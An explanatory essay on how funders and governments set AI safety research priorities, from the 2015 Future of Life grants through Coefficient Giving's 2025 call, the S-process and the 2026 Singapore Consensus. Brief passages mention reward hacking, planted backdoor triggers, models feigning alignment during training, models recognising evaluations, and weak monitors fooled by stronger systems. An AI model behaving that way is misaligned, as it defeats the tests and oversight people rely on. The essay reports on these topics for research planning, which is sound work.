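# How Funders and Governments Set Priorities for AI Safety Research

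## Who decides what AI safety research gets done

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, whether through design errors, misuse, or loss of human control. Some researchers work on *alignment*, which means making an AI system pursue the goals and behave in the ways its designers or users intend. Others build *evaluations*, which test what a system can do or tends to do, and others study law, labour markets or weapons. All of them need salaries, and many need time on expensive computers. No funder can pay for everything that looks worthwhile, so somebody has to choose which research to fund.

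Choosing which research to fund is hard because nobody knows in advance which projects will fail, and because the benefits come at different times. A better detector of AI-generated abuse images would help people this year, while a method for controlling systems far more capable than today's would help only if such systems are built, though it might then help a great deal. *Present harms* are those that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, fraud, sexual abuse images and damage to mental health. *Catastrophic risk* is the possibility of very large-scale harm, such as mass deaths or loss of human control over AI; definitions differ on how large the harm must be. Funding work on one usually leaves less money for the other, although some projects address both.

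### Funders and their instruments

Four kinds of organization decide most of what AI safety research gets done. Government AI institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, test AI systems and pay outside researchers. Science agencies, such as the US National Science Foundation (NSF), spend public money on many fields, and AI safety is a small one. Philanthropic funders give away private fortunes and answer to few people besides the donor. AI companies employ their own safety researchers and control the most capable systems, which other researchers want to study.

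How a funder spends can matter as much as what it hopes to achieve. A *roadmap* is a published document that sets out what research its writers want, sometimes with an order or dates. It commits no money, though funders may adopt it. A *call for proposals* is a funder's public invitation to apply for grants within stated research areas, so the outcome depends on who applies. An in-house team works on what its managers assign. A funder that makes a large grant to one organisation or centre leaves most later choices to the people who run it. *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (University of Oxford, 2015) announced an early example, £1m for an Oxford institute and a Cambridge centre to do policy and technical research on machine intelligence. Computing credits, which are free time on somebody else's machines or models, affect what researchers can study at all. Dan Hendrycks,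 a machine-learning researcher, said academics rarely test how well large systems withstand attack because they are short of computing power.

A *research area* is a group of related open problems that a funder can support as a unit, such as evaluations of cyber capabilities. It becomes a *research priority* when an organization says it should get more resources than it does now, or get them sooner. Many documents with "priorities" in the title only list worthwhile research, so they don't set priorities in this sense.

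### Three questions that funders confuse

Much muddled argument about research funding comes from treating these as one question:

1. Which risk is worst?
2. Which knowledge is missing?
3. Where would extra research money help most?

A ranking of risks is based on how likely and how bad each harm would be, so it doesn't show whether research would help. A *research gap* is missing knowledge that people need to reduce a harm, which is different from a known remedy that nobody has adopted. If hospitals leave a well-understood software flaw unpatched, for example, they need technicians and perhaps an inspector, and a research grant would do little. Where to spend more money depends on *marginal value*, the benefit of the next unit of money rather than the average benefit of all the money spent. Marginal value depends on an area's *importance* (how much harm people would avoid if researchers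 solved its problems and the solutions came into use), its *tractability* (how much progress a given addition of resources would bring) and its *neglectedness* (how few resources it already receives, relative to what it could use). Some funders combine the three in a formula.

In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with limited means, Hendrycks scored research problems from one to three for importance, neglectedness and tractability. Adversarial robustness, automated moral philosophy and power-averseness all got the top score for importance. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to withstand inputs designed to fool it. Automated moral philosophy would mean building systems that can find faults in the values people give to machines, and power-averseness would mean training models to avoid gaining more power than they need.

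Asking only which risk is worst therefore does not help a funder choose among the three. A funder looking for missing knowledge would choose moral philosophy, where Hendrycks described current work as "Nothing", but he also gave it the lowest mark for tractability. An extra researcher would probably do the most good on power-averseness, where he counted a handful of people and plenty of easy early work. Adversarial robustness came last on neglectedness because it already had many researchers. These are rough judgements on a three-point scale, and the head counts have surely changed since, but the example does not depend on them being exact.

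### The 2015 priorities and the first grants

In January 2015, shortly after holding a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for more research on making AI "robust and beneficial". The institute is a non-profit founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm. The letter eventually collected over 8,000 signatures. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), first released as an attachment to the letter, lists research that the signatories might support.

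The document had two parts. The short-term part covered economics (which jobs will machines take over, and in what order?), law and ethics (who is liable when a self-driving car crashes?), and computer science. The computer science was divided into four topics: *verification*, or proving that a system meets its formal specification; *validity*, or making sure that a system that meets its specification does nothing unwanted; *security* against manipulation; and *control* by humans once the system is running. The long-term part covered the same four topics for systems that might one day surpass people in most cognitive tasks. In computer science, then, the two parts differed more in the kinds of system they covered than in their topics.

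Russell and colleagues defended spending on long-term research by comparing it to home insurance. Householders pay a modest premium because the chance of a fire is not negligible, even though they don't expect one. They added that eminent scientists have a poor record of declaring technologies impossible, and cited Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. One famous mistake shows little about how often sceptics are wrong, but the argument requires only that nobody can be confident the probability is tiny. It supports some spending, but doesn't establish how much, or whether verification should come before labour forecasts.

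Russell and colleagues called their examples of research non-exhaustive and did not rank them by merit. They developed the examples in consultation with others, crediting two people with major input and thanking many others for comments, including the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, the law professor Ryan Calo and Demis Hassabis of the AI company DeepMind.

After Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million, the institute released a call for proposals on 22 January 2015 and paid out the grants on 1 September (Kumar, *Grants Timeline*, 2016). The institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) offered about $6 million in this first round. Project grants ran from roughly $100,000 to $500,000 for up to three years, and larger centre grants were for research on AI policy. Reviewers were to rate proposals by "expected positive impact per dollar", and one factor was a project's chance of success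 multiplied by its importance if it succeeded. Under that rule, a one-in-ten chance of a result worth 100 counts the same as a certain result worth 10, so the institute could justify funding high-risk work.

Applicants also had to show that their work would make AI more robust or beneficial, not just more capable. The institute gave priority to research that would still hold if AI greatly surpassed its 2015 abilities, including near-term work likely to be a first step towards such research. It wanted projects that the NSF, the US defence research agency DARPA or company laboratories would turn down as too speculative or too long-term. It expected to spend about 50% of the money on computer science, 20% on policy, 15% on education, and 15% on law, ethics and economics combined, but these shares could change with the number and quality of applications. The priorities document therefore guided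 what was eligible, while applicants and peer reviewers determined how much each area got.

Tegmark (2015) announced in *And the winners are…* that 37 winning teams, chosen from almost 300 proposals, would share about $7 million over three years. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making project of the foundation Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, had increased the total by $1,186,000. Its staff had read the first-round applications with help from Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser and later the head of the AI company Anthropic, and had concluded that $6 million would force the panel to reject promising work. They attended the final panel meeting and chose an amount large enough to fund every proposal the panel ranked among the strongest.

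In its published account, Open Philanthropy was unusually frank about how it reasoned when it could not rank research areas. It thought it premature to predict which directions would matter once AI became dangerous, so it welcomed a variety of them. It judged it very unlikely that the additional projects would have won grants from this call without its money, though some might have found funding elsewhere. It also noted that it relied for information on the Future of Life Institute, which was asking it for funds. The institute's estimate of the number of high-quality first-round proposals had led Open Philanthropy to expect more very strong proposals than its staff found when they read them.

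Administrative rules also shaped the research. Musk's money came in equal yearly instalments of $2 million, so one-year and two-year projects would have left part of the later instalments unspent. Open Philanthropy's grant got around this problem, and a number of applicants agreed to spread their work over more years. The institute also told finalists that proposals under $100,000 stood a better chance. Several applicants then considered withdrawing because a small grant was not worth the effort of a long application, and some strong proposals from leading institutions did drop out between rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that this helped explain why deep learning, the technique behind nearly every AI system that people now worry about, was somewhat under-represented among the winners, even though no one had decided to give it low priority.

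Few people were involved. Daniel Dewey co-wrote the priorities document and helped to run the call, and by the time Open Philanthropy reviewed the grants a year and a half into the projects, he had become its programme officer for risks from advanced AI. One winning team cited the priorities document to justify its work in a technical abstract, which is in the Future of Life Institute's archive of funded projects. None of this is improper in a new field with few specialists, but it means that the priorities document, the grants and the funded research were not independent signs of what mattered.

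### The lists of 2016 and 2021

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues wanted working machine-learning researchers to start running experiments, which was a different aim from that of the 2015 document. They thought public discussion had focused on superintelligent machines and become needlessly speculative, and they preferred problems "ready for experimentation today". The paper covers *accidents*, in which a designer has a goal in mind but the resulting system does something harmful and unexpected.

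"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorted accidents by where the design goes wrong and illustrated each problem with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The designer may state the wrong objective. A robot whose only objective is cleaning may knock over a vase to save time (negative side effects) or switch off its vision so that it sees no mess (reward hacking). The designer may also know the right objective but be unable to check it often enough. For example, the robot cannot ask, for every stray object, whether somebody has lost it (scalable oversight). Finally, the learning process may cause accidents. The robot may experiment by putting a wet mop into an electrical socket (safe exploration), or carry habits from the office to a factory floor where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

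Choosing problems that are ready for experiment is a sensible way to get people working. But it doesn't measure which problem would do the most damage, and it excludes grave problems for which nobody can yet design an experiment. Amodei and colleagues strongly supported work on privacy, fairness, security and policy but left it outside their scope, so their list was not a plan for dividing a budget across AI safety as a whole. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) later matched three of the five problems with real-world cases to look for aspects of the harm that such frameworks miss.

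In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) set out twelve problems as what they called a new roadmap. They chose problems where greater capability could be expected to make systems less safe, or that seemed likely to become harder within the decade. The problems fall into four areas: robustness to attacks and rare events; monitoring; alignment; and systemic safety, which means using machine learning to reduce dangers in a system's surroundings, such as cyberattacks. Some carried over from the 2016 list. Others were new, notably the abilities that large models acquire without their makers intending or noticing it.

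Timing was central to the case Hendrycks and colleagues made. They cited an estimate that engineers make about 75% of the most critical safety decisions early in development, and inferred that late research has to work around bad designs. The figure comes from a 1984 report on buying aircraft, so it is weak evidence at best about software that a company can retrain. The inference is still reasonable, but it favours early work in general, not any particular one of the twelve problems.

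"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" includes an appendix that rates each problem for importance, neglectedness and tractability. The use of machine learning for cybersecurity, for instance, got top marks for both neglectedness and tractability. The paper advises caution with the ratings because they show where one more researcher might do the most good, and the neglected problems would soon be crowded if the whole community followed them. The importance scale is also biased towards catastrophic risks. Even its lowest mark requires that progress reduce the risk of catastrophe, so it has no mark for a problem whose solution would prevent only everyday harms. Like "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), the paper supports research on fairness and privacy but leaves it out of scope.

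The audience also affected the presentation. Hendrycks explained in his forum post that the 2021 paper was for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. The post covered much of the same material but gave that risk as the reason. Authors may give the reasons they expect their readers to accept, so a list of research priorities may not fully reflect the thinking behind it.

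### Four grounds for choosing

Funders and governments now defend their choices mainly on four grounds. The first is how much good extra money would do, which the Future of Life Institute was already considering in 2015 when it asked for impact per dollar. The second is scientific agreement. A funder may trust priorities that a broad group of researchers endorses, such as those in the Singapore Consensus, an international research agenda from 2025. The third is a public body's mission. A government that sets up an institute to protect national security expects it to study threats to national security, even if a philanthropist who can fund anything could get better value elsewhere. The fourth is the harm that people suffer now, and those who press this ground often deny that work on speculative catastrophes should draw on the same money at all.

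## Funding where extra money should reduce the most risk

Philanthropic funders, who can support almost anything they like, often aim to give the next dollar to the work where it would reduce expected harm the most. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so even a small cut in the probability of a vast disaster can matter a great deal.

Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has worked this way for most of its history. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger explained that an extra dollar should do about the same amount of good in any of the organization's funds. If it would do more in one of them, staff should move money there until the advantage is gone.

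Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued for applying this reasoning to problems within AI safety in *Optimizing AI Safety Research*, a Future of Life Institute interview from around the time of the institute's 2018 grants competition. Because work on one problem delays work on another, he wanted analysts to forecast which kinds of work the field would soon have plenty of and which it would lack, so that funders could direct money to the shortages. On that view, current spending is only a proxy for neglectedness, because an area with little money is a poor choice for a grant if a dozen laboratories are about to take it up anyway.

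His colleagues tried to quantify this. Seb Farquhar, at the Centre for Effective Altruism, looked at the field's spending and concluded that strategy, outreach and policy had not kept pace with its growth. Max Dalton built a mathematical model of how money and people produce progress, partly to compare the effects of spending on strategy and on technical research.

The best choice also depends on how soon machines will match human abilities. If that is five years away, researchers should perhaps stick to essentials such as making AI systems more transparent, whereas thirty years would leave room for theory. Cotton-Barratt thought people were bad at anticipating disruptive change, and that researchers had more leverage over near-term scenarios because they could tell what those would look like. Because near-term work is more tractable in this sense, a funder could favour it even while thinking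 the distant scenarios matter more. The interview's example of wasted effort was researchers spending years on making neural networks safe, only for advanced AI to arrive on a quite different design. That has not happened so far. Nearly all the research areas that Open Philanthropy chose in 2025 concern large language models, which are neural networks.

### Three ratios that multiply to marginal value

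People often use importance, tractability and neglectedness loosely, as three things to have in mind or to score from one to three. If a funder defines them as ratios, they multiply to give exactly what it wants to know, the good that an extra dollar does:

> good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in spending) × (percentage increase in spending ÷ extra dollars)

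The first ratio, importance, is the value of solving the whole problem, if each percentage point of progress is worth the same. Tractability is the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in spending would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage increase in spending that an extra dollar represents, which depends only on current spending. An extra $1m is a 20% increase for an area that receives $5m a year, but a 2% increase for one that receives $50m.

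The share solved and the percentage increase each appear once as a numerator and once as a denominator, so they cancel, and the formula is true by algebra for any area. A funder therefore learns nothing from it until someone estimates the ratios. The proviso about importance also matters, because completing half of a vaccine programme may save half the lives, but a method that keeps an AI system under control half the time might be worth very little.

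Coefficient Giving chose its focus areas by these three criteria, according to its job advertisement *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety* (2025). Some other groups, including Forethought, call importance "scale." Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) applies the framework to a much larger question, whether to work on humanity's survival or on how good the future will be if humanity survives.

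Most users of the formula add an assumption about how progress depends on money, usually that returns are logarithmic. Each doubling of spending then solves the same additional share of the problem, so going from $5m to $10m achieves as much as going from $50m to $100m. If R is current spending, V is the value of solving the whole problem, and k is a constant that expresses tractability, then the share solved is k × ln R plus another constant, and its rate of increase is k ÷ R. The marginal value of money is therefore V × k ÷ R, which halves when current spending doubles.

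The assumption is plausible because people tend to do the easiest and most promising work first. But it fails at the extremes. It implies that the marginal value of funding is infinite in an area with no spending, and that enough doublings of spending would solve more than 100% of an area's problem. Funders can trust it, if at all, only for moderate changes from an area's current funding.

### A worked example

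Suppose that solving area A would prevent 100 units of harm and solving area B would prevent 40. A receives $50m a year and B receives $5m. Doubling the spending on either area would solve 10% of it.

An extra $1m does nearly four times as much good in B as in A, but a funder who considers only importance will choose A, which is two and a half times as important. In A, the money raises spending by 2%, or about 0.029 of a doubling, which solves about 0.29% of the problem and gains 0.29 units. In B, it is about 0.26 of a doubling, which solves 2.6% of the problem and gains 1.05 units.

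B's advantage shrinks as it receives more money. Once B's total funding reaches $20m, a further dollar does the same good in either area. A funder with $15m should therefore give it all to B, and a funder with more should split the rest between the two. With $50m, the best division is $25m each, which brings A to $75m and B to $30m. A large funder who follows the rule will usually support both areas, so the rule does not require anyone to abandon the more important problem.

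### When an area cannot use the money

The answer changes if B has too few trained researchers to use all the money. If B could use only $200,000 of the extra million this year, the grant would yield about 0.23 units there, less than the 0.29 it would yield in A. The funder would do better to give B $200,000 and A the remaining $800,000, for a total of about 0.46 units.

AI safety was once in this position. Berger recalled that when his organization began funding the field in 2015, it was short of both talent and clear ideas about what to do, so most of the early money went to training people and starting research centres. By early 2025, the organization's technical staff had concluded that more capable AI models were making safety experiments more tractable, and that the field was now limited by money and people rather than by a lack of useful lines of research.

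Some work also needs a minimum scale. Suppose nothing more can happen in B until someone builds an $8m secure laboratory, after which B's returns follow the same curve as before. The first million achieves nothing by itself, so a small donor should choose A or find partners. A funder with $8m should still choose B, where the money would yield about 5.5 units, compared with 2.1 in A.

Berger wrote in his letter that many of the organization's best grants were "deeply inframarginal", meaning that they did far more good per dollar than the weakest grants it was willing to make. These opportunities had not existed until staff recruited a founder or more or less built the grantee organization themselves, so comparing marginal dollars across existing projects would have missed them. With budgets rising in nearly every fund, Berger wanted his staff to think less about marginal trade-offs and more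 about ambitious goals, though he added that the trade-offs had not gone away.

Staff time may be scarcer than money. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI and biosecurity work identified staff time as the main limit on what that work could achieve. If so, the funder should ask how much good it does per hour of staff time. Suppose a $100,000 grant yields 1 unit of good and takes 20 hours to investigate, while a $2m grant yields 10 units and takes 50 hours. The small grant does twice as much good per dollar, but the large one does four times as much per hour. This may partly explain why Coefficient Giving made most of its catastrophic-risk grants above $20m in 2026, including $160m for a new alignment organization called Resolution.

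### Open Philanthropy's 2025 call

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40m over five months for technical safety research, with substantially more available if the applications were good enough. It covered 21 research areas in five clusters. Staff marked eight areas as favourites and three others as areas where proposals would have to meet a high standard.

| Cluster | Areas | Favourites | High bar | An example of the research |
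|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | 5 | 4 | 0 | Planting a hidden trigger in a model, then testing whether standard training removes it |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour | 5 | 2 | 0 | Finding out when a model pretends to share its developers' aims during training |
| Model transparency | 7 | 1 | 1 | Using a model's internal signals to steer it or to find inputs that make it fail |
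| Trust from first principles | 2 | 1 | 0 | Estimating the probability of a failure too rare to turn up in ordinary testing |
| Alternative approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 | Devising entirely new plans for aligning systems far more capable than people |

Two scenarios guided the choice. In one, AI systems that can do most office work arrive within a few years, take on important roles in business, government or the armed forces, and turn out to have goals that nobody gave them. In the other, AI far surpasses human ability, and existing safety techniques fail because most of them work only if the AI cannot outwit its human supervisors.

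Staff drew up the list with their technical advisers, looking for areas with "high leverage". They published no scores for importance, tractability or neglectedness. They said the list was biased towards areas that the people judging the grants already knew, was not meant to show which directions mattered most, and would probably change.

The areas with a high bar show that Open Philanthropy did not set priorities by importance alone. It took seriously the possibility that no approach then under discussion would be enough to align superintelligent systems, yet it discouraged most applicants from proposing new ones. The call does not explain why, but staff may have expected few such proposals to succeed, or doubted that they could tell the good ones from the bad. In a footnote to the original version, *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), Open Philanthropy acknowledged that fundamental research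 often takes years or decades to produce usable techniques, but said there might still be time.

The application process was simpler than the long one used in 2015. Researchers began with a 300-word expression of interest and could expect an answer within two weeks. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5m and could pay for anything from computing credits to the launch of a new institute. Staff described the call as partly an experiment to gauge demand. This was sensible because the value of extra money in an area depends on whether anyone there can use it, and applications are some evidence of that.

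Demand was high. Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants rose from $46m in 2024 to $157m in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants, and Berger partly credited the call. The total includes grants made outside the call, and his letter does not break it down by the 21 areas, so it is unclear whether the favourites got most of the money. Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of this giving, attributes to the call, for example, a $1.1m grant to Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory. The money was for collaborations with outside researchers on projects related to the call, and such a grant probably leaves much of the choice of projects to Redwood.

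In practice, much depends on the judgement of individual grantmakers. When Coefficient Giving advertised for new grantmakers, it said it expected to rely heavily on their "inside views" about single grants and often about entire research agendas. Inside views are the conclusions people reach by thinking a question through for themselves instead of deferring to others.

### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organizes donations from a small number of wealthy people, also relies on individual judgement, but it requires its assessors to write their judgements as curves. According to a copy of its home page kept by the reference site Longterm Wiki, it had arranged about $152m in gifts and grants since 2019, including $35m in 2025.

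The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-process recommendations announcement* describes the method. Several recommenders read the applications. For each application, every recommender states a marginal value function, which is a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do as the grant gets larger. The recommenders discuss the applications and adjust their curves. The donors also state curves, which show how much they value letting each recommender direct the next dollar. An algorithm then uses all the curves to simulate the results of donors delegating their money in various ways.

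A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this differs from averaging. A donor has $400,000 to give in steps of $100,000. Two recommenders, Ana and Ben, have each valued a first and second $100,000 for each of three organizations.

| Organization | Ana: first, second $100,000 | Ben: first, second $100,000 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing laboratory | 8, 6 | 6, 4 | 7, 5 |
| Training programme | 7, 5 | 6, 4 | 6.5, 4.5 |
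| Theory group | 0, 0 | 8, 7 | 4, 3.5 |

If the donor used the averages, the four highest values would be 7, 6.5, 5 and 4.5. The laboratory and the training programme would get $200,000 each, and the theory group would get nothing.

Suppose the donor trusts Ana and Ben equally, so they take turns, each putting $100,000 wherever their own curve is highest. Ana funds the laboratory (8) and then the training programme (7), because she values a second $100,000 for the laboratory at only 6. Ben funds the theory group twice (8 and 7). The theory group gets $200,000 and the others get $100,000 each. If the donor trusts Ana more and gives her three of the four turns, she uses the extra one for the laboratory, which then gets $200,000 while the others get $100,000 each. Discussion can also change the result. If Ana convinces Ben that the theory group could not spend a second $100,000, he will lower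 his 7, and that money will go to one of the other two organizations.

Averaging makes sense only if Ana's 8 means the same as Ben's 8, and there is no good way to check that. Taking turns avoids this problem because each of them compares only their own numbers.

The fund intends this result. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement*, the process favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that all of them would support. Donors may also make grants that the process did not endorse. This protects unusual ideas, which committees tend to reject. The drawback is that the recommender most excited about a project is also the one most likely to have overestimated it, and adding recommenders makes it more likely that one of them has made a large mistake. In the simplified version, Ana could not have stopped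 the grant to the theory group even if she had thought its work would do harm.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

Nobody has measured how much of a safety problem would be solved by doubling its funding. Critics of the formula can fairly object that multiplying three guesses only produces another guess. Supporters usually answer that funders have to choose anyway, and that a written estimate is easier to correct than a hunch. They also point out that rough numbers can be enough to choose between options that differ widely.

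In the worked example, the extra million would do more good in A if doubling the spending on B solved less than about 2.7% of the problem instead of 10%. This would happen if B were half as important and half as tractable as the funder thought. Errors of that size are easy to make, as Berger's account shows. He had been sceptical that work on AI risk was as important or as tractable as his colleagues believed, and had kept half-expecting AI progress to slow down. By 2026 he thought people who had forecast that human-level AI would arrive rapidly had been much more accurate than he had.

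Guesses can also be biased. Dalton's model suited technical research best, because an improved training method gives clearer feedback than research on a topic like the ethics of AI strategy, which might still be vital. A funder that trusts only what it can model will therefore tend to underfund strategy research. The 2025 call had a similar bias towards what its evaluators knew.

Coefficient Giving currently diversifies its funding. Berger wrote that it had no single theory of how to make AI go well and preferred work that looked good across many possible futures. One team plans for the chance that AI will transform society within the next few years, while the others plan for a range of dates. This is a reasonable response to uncertainty, but it also means that the formula offers less guidance than its precision suggests and is more useful for ruling out poor options than for choosing between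 good ones.

### Why an area is short of money

An area may have little money because informed people looked at it and saw no way to make progress. The assumption in the worked example that doubling spending would solve 10% of either area is especially doubtful when one area has so much less funding than the other. If B has less funding because it is harder, its low spending makes it look attractive, while the calculation leaves out its difficulty.

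Funders should find out why an area is short of money before they treat the shortage as an opportunity. The reason may be harmless, such as that the work earns no profit, is unfashionable, or gave nobody a reason to attempt it until recently. But if several capable groups have tried and given up, that is a warning. A small trial grant can help funders tell which kind of reason applies, and it costs little if the area proves hopeless.

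Berger gave an example of a neglected project that succeeded after his organization funded it. In 2019, the organization gave $250,000 to what later became ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, a training programme for safety researchers that was then a side project of people connected with a Stanford student initiative. Its first cohort had five fellows. The programme now runs several cohorts a year, each of around 100 people, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. But Berger chose the example because it succeeded, and his letter does not list the early grants that failed. The example therefore shows that funders can be wrong to neglect a project, but not how often they are wrong.

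Coefficient Giving also doesn't fund work just because it is neglected. It expected to keep turning down many proposals in 2026, including good ones, even while sharply increasing its budget, so that it could concentrate on the work it considered most important.

### A few funders with similar beliefs

Philanthropic money for AI safety comes from very few sources. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025. One foundation, Good Ventures, supplied roughly four-fifths of that, and other donors gave a little over $200m. Coefficient Giving committed $351m of the total to technical AI safety, AI security and building up the field, and it expected to commit more than $1 billion to this work in 2026. The $351m was ten times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund arranged for all purposes in 2025.

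There are also few grantmakers. In late 2025, Coefficient Giving's technical safety team had three, who were so short of time that they had to "aggressively triage" promising proposals. According to a recruiting notice, *Technical AI Safety Roles at Open Philanthropy* (2025), a single new grantmaker would probably choose where tens of millions of dollars went each year. Coefficient Giving presented this as an attraction of the job, since grantmakers set incentives for the entire field.

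Such incentives can narrow research without anyone intending it. The 2025 call warned applicants that staff might ask them to connect their proposals to the two scenarios about AI systems with unintended goals. A researcher who finds those scenarios far-fetched can write the proposal to fit, choose another topic or apply elsewhere. Students then train in the funded areas, and some of them become the experts who advise on the next call. If the original list left out something important, few people may be around to point it out. The same beliefs shape calls on other subjects, such as Coefficient Giving's call for research on AI governance, which starts from the view that AI could cause catastrophic harm within about 15 years.

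Berger warned against becoming the sort of funder that thinks it has all the answers and treats grantees almost as subcontractors. In his view, one virtue of the marginal approach is that it leaves room for people who know their own area better than the funder does, because the funder judges only whether a proposal does enough good per dollar, whatever strategy lies behind it. That is a fair defence of the approach, but his organization is also moving towards founding new groups that its own staff think should exist, which gives their beliefs more influence over the field.

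More donors would help only if they brought independent judgement. Coefficient Giving has expanded the team that works with outside donors from two people to ten, but if those donors follow its advice, the same few grantmakers will be choosing for more people. The S-process does somewhat better, because several recommenders who are free to disagree assess where each donor's money should go. One of the fund's donors has been Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. According to Longterm Wiki, he provided $79,000 in the 2025 round for an Agent Foundations Field Network project on the theory of goal-directed systems, a subject that is not among the 21 areas in Open Philanthropy's call.

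Researchers rejected by both funders have other options. The original version of the 2025 call listed several, including the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, the Foresight Institute and three programmes run by Britain's AI Security Institute, which chooses what to fund based on a government's priorities.

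## Roadmaps built on scientific agreement

If a handful of like-minded grantmakers choose most of the research, the whole field may share their blind spots. One safeguard is to ask a larger and more varied group of scientists what needs doing, and to prioritize whatever they agree on. Agreement is most persuasive between people whose employers or governments compete. If researchers at OpenAI and Huawei both want better tests for dangerous capabilities, they are probably not just promoting a company or a country. They may still share an interest, since AI researchers everywhere gain when governments spend more on AI research.

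The most prominent attempt to set priorities through scientific agreement is the Singapore Consensus, which came out of meetings that Singapore hosted in 2025 and 2026. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) wrote the first edition, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) revised it in July 2026 as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

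### Writing the 2026 edition

Both editions of the Consensus draw on the International AI Safety Report, an assessment of AI's capabilities and risks. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, and it had the backing of 29 national governments when the second edition of the Consensus came out. The Safety Report reviews what scientists know, and the Consensus turns gaps in that knowledge into research topics.

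Song and colleagues, for example, quoted the Safety Report on how much experts disagree about the chance that AI systems will escape human control within several years. Some experts find it implausible, some find it likely, and others give it a modest probability but think it deserves attention because the harm could be so severe. Without taking a side, Song and colleagues concluded that the disagreement showed a need for better ways to assess the risk. It is easier to agree on research than on the risk itself, because people who disagree about a danger can still agree to measure it.

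For the 2026 edition, the writers combined proposals from the Safety Report with other recent research agendas. The 2025 edition had used agendas from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute, among others. The draft went to a 14-person steering committee, including four members from Chinese universities or laboratories, and to all participants in a meeting in Singapore on 18–19 May 2026. The writers then revised it through several rounds of comments, aiming to keep the points on which contributors broadly agreed. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, up from 11 countries in 2025.

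The contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance, and of government AI institutes in Britain, Japan and Korea. Two people came from a Chinese government research academy, but nobody on the list came from a US federal agency. All took part as individuals, so their participation does not commit their employers to anything.

Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who co-wrote the 2015 priorities document, sat on the committees for both editions. Three of the 2015 topics (verification, validity and control) remain in the headings with little change, perhaps because the categories are sound, or perhaps only because the same people keep using them.

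### Four areas, with an open problem from each

The 2026 edition groups research into four areas that work as successive lines of defence, so that each can catch some of what the others miss.

*Risk assessment* means finding out how likely and how severe a harm would be. One open problem is how to test a model that can detect that it is being tested. A safety test is informative only if the model behaves the same way when it is not being tested. When Apollo Research, an independent testing organization, evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the model's output so often identified the tests as evaluations that Apollo concluded they could not give reliable evidence of alignment. Researchers can try to remove the cues that reveal a test, but Bengio and colleagues think it is unclear how reliably future systems will recognize even well-designed tests.

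*Development* covers deciding what a system should do, building it, and verifying that it does it. One hard problem is removing dangerous knowledge from *open-weight models*, whose internal parameters anyone can download and alter, so that users cannot restore it. Developers can suppress the knowledge after training, which researchers call *unlearning*, but even the best methods withstand only several hundred steps of retraining on harmful material. Keeping the material out of the training data works better. In one experiment, filtering out text about biological hazards made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning it as methods applied after training did. Nobody yet knows which other capabilities filtering works for, or how to filter multilingual text from the whole web accurately.

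*Control* means monitoring a system once it is running and intervening when necessary. Developers would like to use trusted, weaker AI systems to supervise stronger, untrusted ones. This can work only if the weaker system is trustworthy and the stronger one cannot fool it. Nobody has verified the first condition, although developers already use AI for much of their internal safety checking. Bengio and colleagues also caution that companies could use better supervision methods to build systems too capable for people to monitor.

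*Societal resilience* is society's ability to withstand and recover from AI misuse and failures that prevention did not stop. One problem in this area is how to repair software fast enough. New AI models have raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%. Finding a flaw helps defenders only if they fix it before an attacker exploits it, so Bengio and colleagues want research on ways to distribute repairs quickly, including to critical infrastructure.

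### What changed after a year

In 2025, resilience was a single paragraph at the end of the chapter on control. Bengio and colleagues made it a separate area because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. Much of the new chapter, including the sections on incident response and on labelling AI-generated content, came from the old control chapter, but some of it is new, such as the material on measuring how far AI companies have automated their own research.

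The 2026 edition also singles out three subjects, including misuse, as critical in light of the past year. The evidence of misuse is strongest for sexual images. Bengio and colleagues cite a UNICEF finding that 1.2 million children in 11 countries disclosed in the past year that someone had turned their pictures into explicit deepfakes. They also cite an estimate that realistic AI videos of child sexual abuse rose by over 26,000% between 2024 and 2025, though so large an increase implies that there were few such videos in 2024. The evidence on biological weapons is less direct. Models have outscored PhD-level experts on some tests, and several developers say they can no longer rule out a high risk, but a test score does not show that a novice could make a weapon with a model's help.

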